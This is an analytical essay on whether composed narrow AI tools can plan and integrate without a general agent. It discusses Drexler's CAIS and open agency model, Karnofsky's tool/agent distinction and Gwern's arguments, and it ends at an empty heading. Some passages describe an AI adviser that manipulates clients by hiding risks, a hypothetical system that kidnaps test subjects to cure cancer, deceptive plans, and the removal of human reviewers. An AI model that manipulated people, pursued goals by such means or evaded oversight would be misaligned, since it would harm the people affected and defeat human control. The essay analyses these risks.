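# Can Composed Narrow AI Tools Supply Planning and Integration Without a General Agent?

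## What narrow tools are and what integration has to do

A narrow AI tool is an AI system for one bounded kind of task. It takes an input, returns an output and does not choose its own tasks. Route planners, speech recognisers and programs that pick out vehicles in satellite photographs are examples. An organisation that owns several such tools still has to make their outputs fit together, and people have traditionally done that work.

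Researchers disagree about whether narrow tools could handle planning and integration. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large enough set of specialised services can supply general capability without any single AI agent in charge, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Other writers expect goal-directed behaviour to return as soon as someone combines the tools. Others expect a network of specialised systems to become generally intelligent as a whole, a hypothesis called patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence).

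### The bridge

A military staff might have four tools. The targeting tool ranks targets by how much their loss would slow the enemy. The logistics tool finds the cheapest routes and timetables for fuel and ammunition. The planning tool turns an objective into a sequence of operations, and the analysis tool processes intelligence reports to estimate where enemy units are and where they will go next. On Monday the targeting tool puts a river bridge at the top of its list because the enemy's reserves have to cross it. The logistics tool's timetable sends the staff's own convoys over the same bridge on Thursday. Each tool is right by its own measure, since destroying the bridge would slow the enemy most and crossing it is the cheapest way to move the fuel.

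Suppose that destroying the bridge would delay the enemy by 10 hours, and that the next-best strike, cratering a road on the far side, would delay them by 7. Destroying the bridge would also force the staff's own convoys into a 6-hour detour, while the crater would not delay the convoys at all. If an hour of delay counts equally for both sides, the bridge strike has a net value of 10 − 6 = 4 hours and the road strike has a net value of 7, so the bridge is the wrong choice for the staff as a whole even though it is first on the targeting list.

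If an hour of enemy delay is worth *w* hours of friendly delay, the bridge strike is worth 10*w* − 6 and the road strike 7*w*, so the bridge strike is better whenever *w* is greater than 2. Neither tool contains *w*, which depends on what the staff is trying to achieve. It is high if a counterattack may come before Thursday and low if the staff's own advance is about to run out of fuel. This kind of dependence is called coupling, the degree to which the best choice in one task depends on choices made in another. With no coupling, the staff could run each tool alone and carry out all the results.

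Something close to this happened on the Rhine in March 1945. The US Army was looking for an intact bridge to seize, while American bombers were trying to destroy the Ludendorff railway bridge at Remagen to slow German supplies. WW2 Days' *Allies Seize Ludendorff Bridge at Remagen, Cross Rhine* dates the last of many raids to 5 March. According to Larson's popular history of the crossing, the bombers were due back on the morning of 7 March, but bad weather stopped them. That afternoon American troops took the bridge, damaged but standing, and about 8,000 of them crossed it within 24 hours. Commanders and their staffs did the integrating, without any AI, but on the morning of 7 March the weather rather than their coordination kept the bombers away.

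### Five functions

Integration is the work that the four tools do not do: dividing a goal into tasks, assigning them, maintaining a shared account of the situation, resolving conflicts between tools, and replanning when something unexpected happens.

The staff's goal might be to get a brigade across the river by Friday and hold the far bank. None of the four tools is built to work out everything this goal requires. Somebody has to break it into questions the tools can answer, such as which strikes would delay the enemy's reserves, or how much fuel the brigade needs on the far bank by Thursday night. If nobody does, each tool keeps answering its standard question, and the staff ends up with a good target list and a good timetable that don't make a workable plan for the crossing. Breaking up the goal carelessly also does harm. The clash over the bridge arose because one tool was given "slow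 the enemy", another was given "supply our troops", and nobody was given the question of which crossings the force should keep.

Each question then needs a tool, a deadline and a place in the queue. If the logistics tool runs first, the staff can give its route to the targeting tool as a list of things to leave standing, which avoids a clash. But that order also gives logistics priority by default, so the bridge is spared even when *w* is well above 2 and it should be destroyed. When nobody assigns tasks, some get done twice and others not at all. For example, either the logistics tool or the analysis tool could check whether the bridge can bear a loaded fuel truck, and the question could easily go to neither.

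Without a shared picture, the staff may not find out that two tools' outputs conflict. The targeting tool may store the bridge as a set of coordinates, and the logistics tool as a link in a road network. Unless a common record ties both entries to one object, each output is correct on its own and the conflict stays hidden. The record also has to include decisions and their timing, or the logistics tool will still route Wednesday's convoys over a bridge that was destroyed on Tuesday.

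Once a conflict has been found, a person or a rule still has to supply *w* to resolve it. The best option may be one that neither tool proposed, such as cratering the road now and destroying the bridge on Thursday night, after the last convoy has crossed. If nobody resolves the conflict, whichever order takes effect first prevails. An air strike can happen within hours and the convoy doesn't leave for three days, so the bridge is destroyed regardless of what it was worth.

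Remagen is most instructive about replanning. Brigadier General William Hoge, whose troops reached the town first, had standing orders to make for Ahrweiler without deviating. According to Larson, he ordered his men to seize the bridge anyway. Higher in the command, Major General Harold Bull of the Supreme Headquarters staff did not want to drop the existing plan for a broad-front advance, and Eisenhower overruled him with the words "To hell with the planners." Lengel notes in *Crossing the Rhine at Remagen* that the capture forced the Allies to shift their strategy for invading central Germany. People did all of this replanning, and it took the authority to abandon a plan as well as the skill to make a new one. In the staff's case, suppose the analysis tool's Tuesday estimate puts the enemy's reserves on a different road. The strike on the bridge would no longer serve its purpose, but it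 would stay in the orders until someone reconsidered it.

The five functions probably don't all need the same kind of machinery. A well-kept database can provide much of a shared picture, and a fixed rule ("never strike a crossing that a convoy needs within five days") can settle a conflict that somebody foresaw. It seems much harder to specify in advance how to divide up an unfamiliar goal or replan after an event that nobody anticipated.

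A system's integrating part is whatever does this work, and it may be a fixed program, a trained model, a person or a staff. An orchestrator is an integrating part that is an AI model and decides which tool or agent to call next. The tools and their integrating part together make up the composite.

### Tools and agents

The usual distinction between a tool and an agent goes back to Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between these two kinds of program.

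Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, showing what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could choose either second step wherever the calculation is separable in the code, and that nearly all software of the time allowed this. He also thought a tool would not need to go out and collect data, because it takes D as fixed, apart perhaps from a few safe look-ups specified beforehand. If more data would help, the tool's output can recommend collecting it.

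On this account, the targeting tool is a tool because it prints a ranked list. If someone connected the same program to a missile battery so that the top item on the list triggered a launch, it would become an agent without becoming more intelligent.

To handle harder cases, we can define an agent slightly more carefully as a system that selects its actions for their effects on the world and would select differently if those effects changed. A system does not qualify just because an observer can describe it as maximising something, since, as Karnofsky remarks, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions. Displaying an answer counts as an action. An ordinary route planner displays the fastest route regardless of what effects this will have. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow the directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for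 the worse, but the planner does not select routes for those effects. If its developers retrained it on the resulting traffic to show each driver whichever route made traffic flow best across the whole city, it would be an agent under this definition, even though people still did all the driving. Gwern cites a real change in this direction at YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system on the rewards that follow from its choices.

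Composites make the distinction even harder to apply. Karnofsky's tool displays its result to a person, who decides what to do. In a composite, the result may go to another program instead. If the planning tool uses the targeting tool's list, and the composite sends the resulting draft out as an order without anyone reviewing it, each tool still only returns an output, but the composite acts. Researchers have proposed formal tests for the separate question of whether the composite also selects its actions for their effects.

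### Services and general intelligence

Drexler prefers to talk about services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. The client may be a person or another program, and a service may itself employ narrower services, which a narrow tool in the strict sense does not do. The bounds limit the task but not the knowledge the system can use for it. In Drexler's example, a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to get a passage right, but its task would still end when the text was translated. So a service can be narrow or broad, and some services in his model are agents with bounded tasks.

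General intelligence is the capacity to handle an indefinitely broad range of tasks, including new ones. Drexler ties it to an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so it does not depend on how many tools a system has. A system with a thousand tools is not general if it cannot handle a task that none of them covers, whereas a much smaller system that could build the missing tool might be. The definition does not involve goals. Drexler thinks people would be inclined to call a coordinated pool of AI resources generally intelligent if it could do theoretical physics, discuss AI tasks in conversation and design spacecraft, even if no single component could do all three.

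Generality and agency are therefore two separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other.

| | Not an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not general** | A route planner that displays directions; the targeting tool that prints a list | A self-driving car; the same targeting program wired to a launcher |
| **General** | Karnofsky's "tool-AGI", which would work out the best action in any field and only report it (hypothetical) | A human staff officer |

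Many disputes about AI confuse generality with agency. Karnofsky accused the Singularity Institute of inferring agency from generality, because he said its writings simply assumed that a general AI would have a central utility function driving it. It is just as easy to infer generality from agency. A missile-defence battery that fires without asking permission is alarming and can look intelligent, but it may be unable to do anything else. Someone who says "these are only advisory tools, so together they can't amount to general intelligence" makes a similar mistake, because a pool of pure advisers could in principle cover every subject.

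Karnofsky's own forecast shows how awkward it is to keep the two apart. He held that a tool-AGI was possible and ought to be the default picture of how general AI would work. The forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits that claim years later and cites the reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute that tool AI is neither trivial to build nor obviously the way general AI will or should develop. The forecast is hard to judge as simply right or wrong, because AI companies did build models with very broad abilities that mostly answered questions, but then placed models of the same kind in loops that run commands and carry out long tasks. Where such a model falls between tool and agent depends largely on what its developers connect it to, which is a reason to look closely at the integrating part of any composite.

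The answer also matters for strategy and law. If narrow tools can integrate one another, a state or firm could coordinate its targeting, supply, planning and analysis faster than any rival's staff could, and gain a large strategic advantage without building a general AI. A treaty or statute that limited only general AI would not prevent this. If integration requires a general model, the same limit would apply to the composite system because its orchestrator would be a general model. If integration requires people, the system can work no faster than they can read, argue and decide.

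## The case that specialised services can plan without a general agent

Drexler treats integration as another service. Programmers already build complex services out of simpler ones, some of which only gather and coordinate the work of others. If that pattern extends far enough, staff could give a planning problem to a set of services and get back a plan, with no agent in charge of the whole process.

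He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, who often pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and then pursues its goals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. His claim about planning is harder to establish than that forecast, because planning is the kind of work that seems most to require an agent.

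### A design office made of services

Drexler's example of a planning task is engineering design, in which a designer has to fit limited materials, time and money to a purpose. He breaks the job into stages rather than giving all of it to one general agent. He admits that a useful design system would look alarming, because it would need a detailed model of the outside world and the ability to form plans and discuss them with people, all features that writers on AI risk had warned about. The familiar solution is to give the whole job to an AGI agent that turns each request into a utility function, a score for every possible state of the world, and then tries to bring about a high-scoring state. Drexler remarks that this solution takes no further thought, because an agent that can by definition do anything can also design things.

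Suppose an army engineer wants a temporary bridge for the brigade's river crossing. The engineer describes it to a conversational interface using ordinary language, sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs, and the interface turns these into an informal description. A second service turns that description into formal specifications, perhaps a span of 90 metres, a load of 60 tonnes and assembly within six hours. The two services then exchange revisions, since the first specification may be impossible to meet or may leave out something the engineer cares about.

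The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Some constraints are unstated, such as the need to avoid drowning the crew during assembly. A shared library keeps indexed, abstracted versions of past designs so that later searches can build on them. Other AI systems develop and upgrade the design services, using advances in basic AI technology and experience from the field. Designs that pass screening and compare well with competing designs go into use, and the army's experience with them informs later designs.

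Drexler says that none of these components has the task of optimising its own structure or a utility function over states of the world. The generate-and-test core comes closest, but it optimises a score on a simulated bridge. A design that would hold 60 tonnes gets the same score whether or not the army ever builds it, so the core cannot raise its score by getting the design built. Drexler also argues that computation spent on anything other than the task makes a service slower and more expensive, so developers who select strongly for performance will tend to eliminate off-task activity.

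This argument is convincing for the components as he describes them, but less so for the loop that joins them. Developers could update the system in two ways without changing the diagram of its architecture. If they use field experience to correct the simulator, the core still optimises a predicted score. If they instead keep whichever version of the system gets the most bridges built, they are selecting it for its effects on its customers, and it starts to meet the definition of an agent.

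All five functions of integration appear in the design office. The first two stages divide up the goal, the order of the stages assigns the work, the specification and the library provide a shared picture, and the scoring settles conflicts between, say, weight and strength. Replanning happens when the engineer changes the request after seeing a proposal. Integration in this hypothetical system therefore comes from a fixed pipeline, a trained language system and a person who says what the bridge is for. Drexler regards the person as a source of value, since finding out what people want is part of design. He would also use models that predict human approval and disapproval, which could fill in requirements the engineer forgot and rule out options with unacceptable side effects.

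The interface is hardly a narrow tool, because it needs wide knowledge to discuss any project. Elsewhere he expects finer specialisation than the diagram shows. Methods for designing integrated circuits differ from methods for aircraft structures or chemical synthesis, and he lists the design of systems made from diverse subsystems as another speciality with its own methods. The staff with the four tools lacks a service of this last kind, which would fit a targeting plan and a supply plan together.

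Drexler applies the same argument to a much broader task, curing cancer. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had imagined a superintelligent system that is ordered to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps test subjects to do it. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many tasks, including modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing rival proposals, allocating money and treating patients. He expects different systems to automate these tasks, including management, while laws and institutional rules keep people overseeing the investments, the experiments on living subjects and the clinical work. On this account, no system has the overall goal of curing cancer that would lead it to kidnap people. Someone must still judge whether the work as a whole is making progress against cancer, and Drexler leaves that to funders, regulators and doctors.

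### Finding the right service

Drexler's general argument starts from organisations. A large company can do what no individual can because it divides knowledge among many people. A chemist, an accountant and a mechanical engineer can train and work in parallel because most of what each knows has little bearing on the others' work. Running a chemical plant draws on all three, but Drexler thinks the knowledge needed to manage across their specialities overlaps only slightly with the knowledge they use themselves. In effect, he assumes that specialities usually depend little on one another.

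The clash over the bridge partly supports his view. A coordinator who knew nothing about explosives or fuel could settle it with the two delay figures, the length of the detour and *w*, but knowing to ask for those figures is harder.

Drexler also points to a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks from a pool of thousands. The experts had no assigned specialities, but during training they came to handle different features of grammar and meaning, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. The component that integrated the experts was trained for that one narrow job. However, it learned together with the experts, on one task with one measure of success. The system is therefore good evidence that specialists can emerge inside a single model, but much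 weaker evidence that separately built tools with different measures of success will work together.

Drexler proposes matching tasks to services from different developers by similarity. Neural networks commonly represent an image, a sentence or a product as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. Training places similar items near one another. If developers trained such a space to hold both tasks and services, a system could place a new task in it and call the nearest service. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, calculated by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products.

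A toy space might have three dimensions, for images, civil engineering and speech. The task "find damaged bridges in these satellite photographs" might sit at (0.8, 0.6, 0). A service that spots vehicles in photographs, at (1, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 to the task. A service that assesses structural damage from photographs, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a speech recogniser at (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0. The system would call the damage service. A real space would also encode properties such as the form of the output and how quickly the answer is needed. The search takes little compute. Drexler cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor.

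He pictures services as tiles that cover the space of tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. When no existing service covers a task, the system can pass it to a slower service that trains a new tool for it. If that fails, an even slower and more expensive service can carry out AI research on the problem. These fallback services would make a large collection of tools general.

But similarity matching only assigns tasks. Even if it sent each of the staff's questions to the right tool, the clash over the bridge would remain unresolved. Drexler expects high-level services to delegate to narrower ones and coordinate them, but he doesn't specify a mechanism for coordination as definitely as he does for lookup.

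He concludes that broad, extensible, integrated services, including long-term planning, are artificial general intelligence. He rejects the assumption that well-integrated general intelligence has to be a unitary agent, meaning a single agent whose parts all serve one set of goals. He argues separately that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. His position implies that specialised services can plan without a general agent, but it does not imply that they can do so without general intelligence.

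The equivalence holds partly by definition. He says the "comprehensive" in CAIS means the same as the "general" in AGI, so anyone who considers CAIS feasible and coherent cannot name a service that an AGI agent would provide and CAIS would not. The argument therefore depends on whether CAIS is feasible. In support, he argues that an AGI agent would need all the same functions inside it, along with some way of coordinating them, and that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". He still thinks someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to and comprehensive services would make it easier.

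### Advice and the incentive to manipulate

A planning service that only gives advice can still steer events through the people who take that advice. Drexler distinguishes between optimising advice for the results it actually produces and optimising it for the results it would produce if the client followed it.

In an invented example, plan X is worth 10 to a client who follows it, and plan Y is worth 8. The client will follow X with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.9, and a plan the client ignores is worth nothing. An adviser optimised for results multiplies value by probability, which gives 5 for X and 7.2 for Y, so it recommends Y, the worse plan. It could score even higher by manipulating the client. If hiding the risks of X raised the chance of acceptance to 0.9, X's score would rise from 5 to 9, above Y's 7.2.

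An adviser optimised for value if followed recommends X, because X is worth 10 when followed and the alternative is worth 8. Persuasion cannot improve its score, because X counts as 10 however likely the client is to accept it. The first adviser maximises *pv*, where *p* is the probability of acceptance and *v* is the plan's value when followed, so its score rises with *p*, while the second maximises *v* alone.

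But the second adviser can leave the client worse off on average. A client who hears only about X gets an expected value of 5, compared with 7.2 from the adviser that recommended Y. Drexler proposes that the adviser present a set of options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, which largely solves this problem. If a client who turns down X would still accept Y nine times out of ten, offering both has an expected value of 5 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 8) = 8.6, without manipulation.

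Developers measuring *v* can observe outcomes only for clients who followed the advice. If they scored the adviser on the average outcome among those clients, it could raise its score by scaring off clients for whom the plan would go badly. This would restore its incentive to influence choices. Drexler's argument requires an estimate of what would happen if this particular client followed the plan, regardless of who tends to accept it.

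He also worries that where developers compete for users, the most appealing advisers may win, just as false news stories often win attention. His argument allows for a planner with no incentive to manipulate its clients, but buyers may prefer one that has such an incentive.

### Who keeps the strategic choices

Even with an honest adviser, somebody has to decide. Drexler expects competition to push people out of that role in some jobs, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, where waiting for a human can mean losing. Strategic plans guide action over a long period, so the quality of a choice matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader who picks from them gives up very little. The higher the decisions people hand over, the smaller the benefit and the greater the risk, so Drexler expects senior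 people to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

A strategy that people choose slowly can still include fast responses. US planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, the staff at the river could fix *w* at 3 until Friday and let software use that value to settle every conflict over a crossing. The bridge strike would then score 30 − 6 = 24 against 21 for the road, and the software would order the strike without asking anyone, under a policy that a person had chosen.

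Drexler expects that surprises will rarely demand a superhumanly fast, large-scale change of strategy, and he thinks a leader under pressure could choose quickly from a menu. Remagen fits this fairly well, since Hoge changed course in time to take the bridge. He might not have been fast enough against an enemy who could replan in minutes, and Gwern expects competition to favour whoever lets the tool act on its own. The leaders would also be choosing from a menu that a machine had written, so the argument about strategy depends on the argument about advice.

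The services might also come to act like an agent without anyone handing over authority. Drexler concedes that coupled services could do this unintentionally. He sees no sharp line between agents and non-agents, or between a system that rationally maximises utility and one whose reactions were shaped by blind selection. He asks for research on which kinds of system might become agent-like, how to avoid this, and how to design assemblies that stay stable and transparent. He observes that no component of the design office has the task of optimising the world, but he does not claim to have shown the same for every system that people might build from such components.

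### One general model in place of many specialists

The report came out a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, and its description of the technology was soon out of date. Drexler wrote that generality in the systems of the time was "a challenge, not a default". Networks that recognised faces were distinct from networks that classified images, and he found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Developers have since gone a long way towards building such a system with foundation models. Each is a single network, trained on very broad data, that people adapt to particular tasks through further training or written instructions alone.

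If a specialist for one task costs *c* to build, specialists for *n* tasks cost *nc*. A general model costs a large sum *G* once and a small sum *a* for each task, or *G* + *na* in total, so it is cheaper when *n* is greater than *G*/(*c* − *a*). With made-up costs of 1,000 for *G*, 10 for *c* and 0.1 for *a*, the general model becomes cheaper at the 102nd task. It may also do many of the tasks better, since what it learns from one can help with another.

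Drexler had described a modular world in which people combine AI services much as they combine software products. Critics who returned to CAIS after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 argued that he had overlooked the possibility that a few companies would instead sell access to a few very large models, as they were by then doing. Copies of such a model share the same training and, apart from what their prompts add, much the same values, so many copies in different roles might behave more like one system than like a market. This matters for safety as well as for forecasting, because Drexler relied on independent services to check one another's proposals, and copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

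Drexler accepted much of this when he revisited the report in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He granted that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument about the complexity of AGI agents, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still defended the idea of specialised services. Developers adapt general models to particular tasks because this makes them cheaper and more reliable, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

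By then he had also proposed a version of the argument that does not need specialists. In what Drexler calls the open agency model, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people select one. A range of task-focused agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report problems so that people can revise it. Most of the proposals go in the bin, which is already how people use language models. He sets this against the picture of a unitary agent:

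| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Internal to the agent | People supply them as prompts |
| **Plans** | Internal and possibly secret | Models write them out and critics compare them |
| **Actions** | The agent takes them all | Different agents take bounded steps |
| **Control** | People confront one powerful, possibly deceptive system | Independent monitors and evaluators guide revisions |

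He thinks the arrangement suits work like building a factory or developing a drug, which takes many skills over a long period. For driving a car or playing a board game, a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble.

The open agency model describes roles and relationships, and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This answers the foundation-model criticism on cost, since the architecture does not depend on specialists being cheaper. In 2019 Drexler described broad capability as largely the product of narrower components, whereas in the open agency model the limits lie in the assignments, and a set of general models working with people can do the integrating. This later version therefore gives little support to the claim that strictly narrow tools can integrate one another.

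A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the open agency model* objects that developers could impose time and budget limits on a unitary agent as well as on an agency. That seems right, so the case for agencies depends more on separating roles. The commenter also doubts that written plans are enough, because a model could write a deceptive one, so engineers would also have to examine its internal activity while it was planning. Other critics argue that either the separate services lack whatever makes a planner capable, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the problem of controlling an AGI. Drexler answers that he never assumed the components would have limited intelligence, and that collusion among them would be fragile.

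Drexler's recent writing keeps the roles and spends more time on why people expect an agent. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces the expectation to biology, since every intelligence people had known had evolved. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism one of the cornerstones of his work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which appeared by January 2026, he develops the contrast: organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers optimise models for performance on tasks. He accepts that a system that persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, but denies that high capability requires such goals.

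The planning process in the *Framework* closely resembles the open agency. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with the help of AI advisers, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and the results inform revisions. People and AI models again do the integration together, and the *Framework* does not require the models to be narrow. Drexler compares this to how organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything. *The Platform*, from the same series, extends the design office to the whole life of a project, from design and development through production and deployment to adaptation.

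Drexler also claims support from recent practice. He writes that systems with several components have become dominant, that orchestration has become central, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks rather than pursue goals autonomously. One can check the first two claims by looking at how the systems are designed, but the third concerns how they behave once they are running. Drexler conceded in 2019 that dividing work neatly into tasks cannot guarantee this behaviour, because coupled services may act like an agent even when nobody designed them to.

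## The case that agency returns when tools are joined

Other writers expect agency to return for more systematic reasons than accidental coupling. One argument is that people will remove themselves from the process because they slow it down. Another is that systems that can act will learn and plan better than systems that only answer questions. A third is that a powerful plan may be dangerous whoever carries it out, and the plan may even be to turn the planner into an agent. These arguments often appear together, but a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others.

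### The cost of waiting for a reviewer

The argument from speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a process can get when only some of its steps speed up. If human review takes a share *h* of the original cycle and automation makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. The gain never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* gets. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole decision.

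Suppose the staff at the river needs 10 hours to get from a new intelligence report to fresh orders, and the commander's review takes 2 of them. Software that did the rest instantly would give a fivefold gain, and after that no improvement in the software would help. Dropping the review becomes more attractive as the tools improve:

| Speed-up of the automated steps | Cycle with review | Cycle without review | Gain from dropping the review |
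|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 hours | 0.8 hours | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.08 hours | 0.08 hours | 26 times |

Gwern concludes that competitors will eventually replace the reviewer with software, even if it is worse in many other respects. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this, but expects the pressure to remain.

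Karnofsky thought that offering suggestions to people was the natural way for software to work. Yudkowsky answers in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software acts without anyone's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix or a factory robot moves its arm. People tend to overlook such programs because they only see the ones that offer them choices. All of his examples are narrow, so a system doesn't need general intelligence to act without human review.

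Still, Amdahl's law describes only how much faster a cycle can run, and a faster cycle is useful only if the situation changes quickly enough to need one. Drexler claims that strategic choices are rarely urgent, which would mean they rarely need a faster cycle. Suppose each hour of waiting causes a loss *c* and review takes *t* hours. The orders contain a serious error with probability *e*, the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of such errors, and an uncaught error causes a loss *L*. Keeping the reviewer is worthwhile if *edL* is greater than *ct*. With *e* at 0.05, *d* at 0.5 and *L* at 400 hours of delay, the commander's review prevents an average of 10 hours of delay. If each hour of waiting causes an hour of delay, the two-hour review adds only 2. Against an incoming missile, *c* is so high that no review could be worthwhile.

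Gwern's best evidence against Drexler is about *d*. In advanced chess, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, left most of the play to the program but still helped a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. This stage looks very much like Drexler's leader choosing from a menu, but it didn't last. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

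The comparison with chess is limited because chess players agree on what counts as winning, while the commander also chooses *w*, the value of an hour of enemy delay. No search algorithm can supply *w*, but the commander can set it once and then leave.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, extends the worry to company strategy in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expects the narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

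People may also keep their authority but stop using it. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that let AI systems choose their business models. It raises the question of whether people would disrupt a strategy that had stopped changing but was still highly profitable, since being able to intervene doesn't give them an incentive to. A staff whose automated orders had worked for a month would be in much the same position.

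Financial markets already show what can happen when separate tools interact. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a response to the CAIS report, cites regulators who found that trading programs operating without human supervision had contributed to a crash. Others credited such programs with much of the quick recovery. The programs were connected only through the market, and nobody had assembled them into a single system. The response also expects military AI to be especially risky, because the incentive to get ahead is strong and military goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio.

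The speed argument is convincing for fast, repetitive work and weaker for slow, high-stakes choices. Where it holds, the joined system has agency, as the targeting tool would if wired to a launcher, but it need not be general. The integrating part could still be a fixed program that handles only bridges and convoys.

### Acting in order to know more

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking, even when speed doesn't matter. To answer a hard question well, a system has to choose which parts of the input to study, how long to compute, what further data to collect and which outside tools to call. He treats these as actions that reinforcement learning can train a system to choose well. Someone trying to build the best tool will therefore keep adding agent-like parts to it.

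Choosing which data to collect can mean that far fewer samples are needed. Suppose a track 1,024 metres long turns from firm to too soft for trucks at one unknown point. Engineers who test spots at random need on the order of a thousand tests to find that point to within a metre or so. If they instead keep testing the midpoint of the section that must contain the change, they need 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern cites a result of this form, in which the number of samples needed for an error of *ε* falls from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*).

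He offers what he calls a trivial proof of the general claim. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and then it behaves as a tool. Let *T* be the set of strategies that only report, and let *A* be the set that also includes strategies that take other actions. Since *A* contains everything in *T*, the best strategy in *A* scores at least as well as the best in *T* on any measure.

For example, suppose the enemy's reserves are on the north road with probability 0.6 and on the south road otherwise. A strike on the right road delays them by 10 hours, and a strike on the wrong one does nothing. A tool with fixed data recommends the north road, for an expected delay of 6 hours. An agent can send a drone to look first, at a loss equivalent to *k* hours of delay, for a net 10 − *k* hours. If *k* is 1, it sends the drone and nets 9 hours. If *k* is 5, it strikes the north road without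 looking and gets the same expected 6 hours as the tool.

This proves that some agent can match or beat any tool, but not that developers will find that agent. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. A badly trained agent could waste drones all week. The measure may also be wrong, and a system with more available actions has more ways to score well on a bad measure.

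Nor does the proof show that every component must be an agent. One small program can compare 10 − *k* with 6 and decide about the drone, while the targeting, logistics and analysis programs remain tools. That program has no score for anything but delay, so wide goals don't follow either. (How much of the world an agent must model in order to choose well is a separate matter, on which there are theorems.)

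The proof even allows for a human who orders each action. Karnofsky's tool could recommend the drone flight and an officer could order it, with the same result apart from the officer's delay. That delay hardly matters for one flight, but a planner that makes thousands of small choices about what to look at next can't wait for an officer each time. So for data from outside the system, much of the performance argument is the speed argument on a smaller scale.

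Gwern's notion of action is also much broader than the agency that people worry about. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. A translation network uses attention without selecting translations based on what readers will do with them. Gwern replies that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, only layers that a system can model and control to varying degrees. That may be right, but it still matters a great deal how many layers a particular system can model and control.

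AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Acting made it far better, but it acted only on a Go board. YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning had a wider reach, because its recommender selected videos for their effects on people. The work's lead author said in a 2019 talk that the switch had produced YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending what they already knew. This is the kind of gain Gwern predicts, though the recommender was still a narrow system.

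### What the best plan contains

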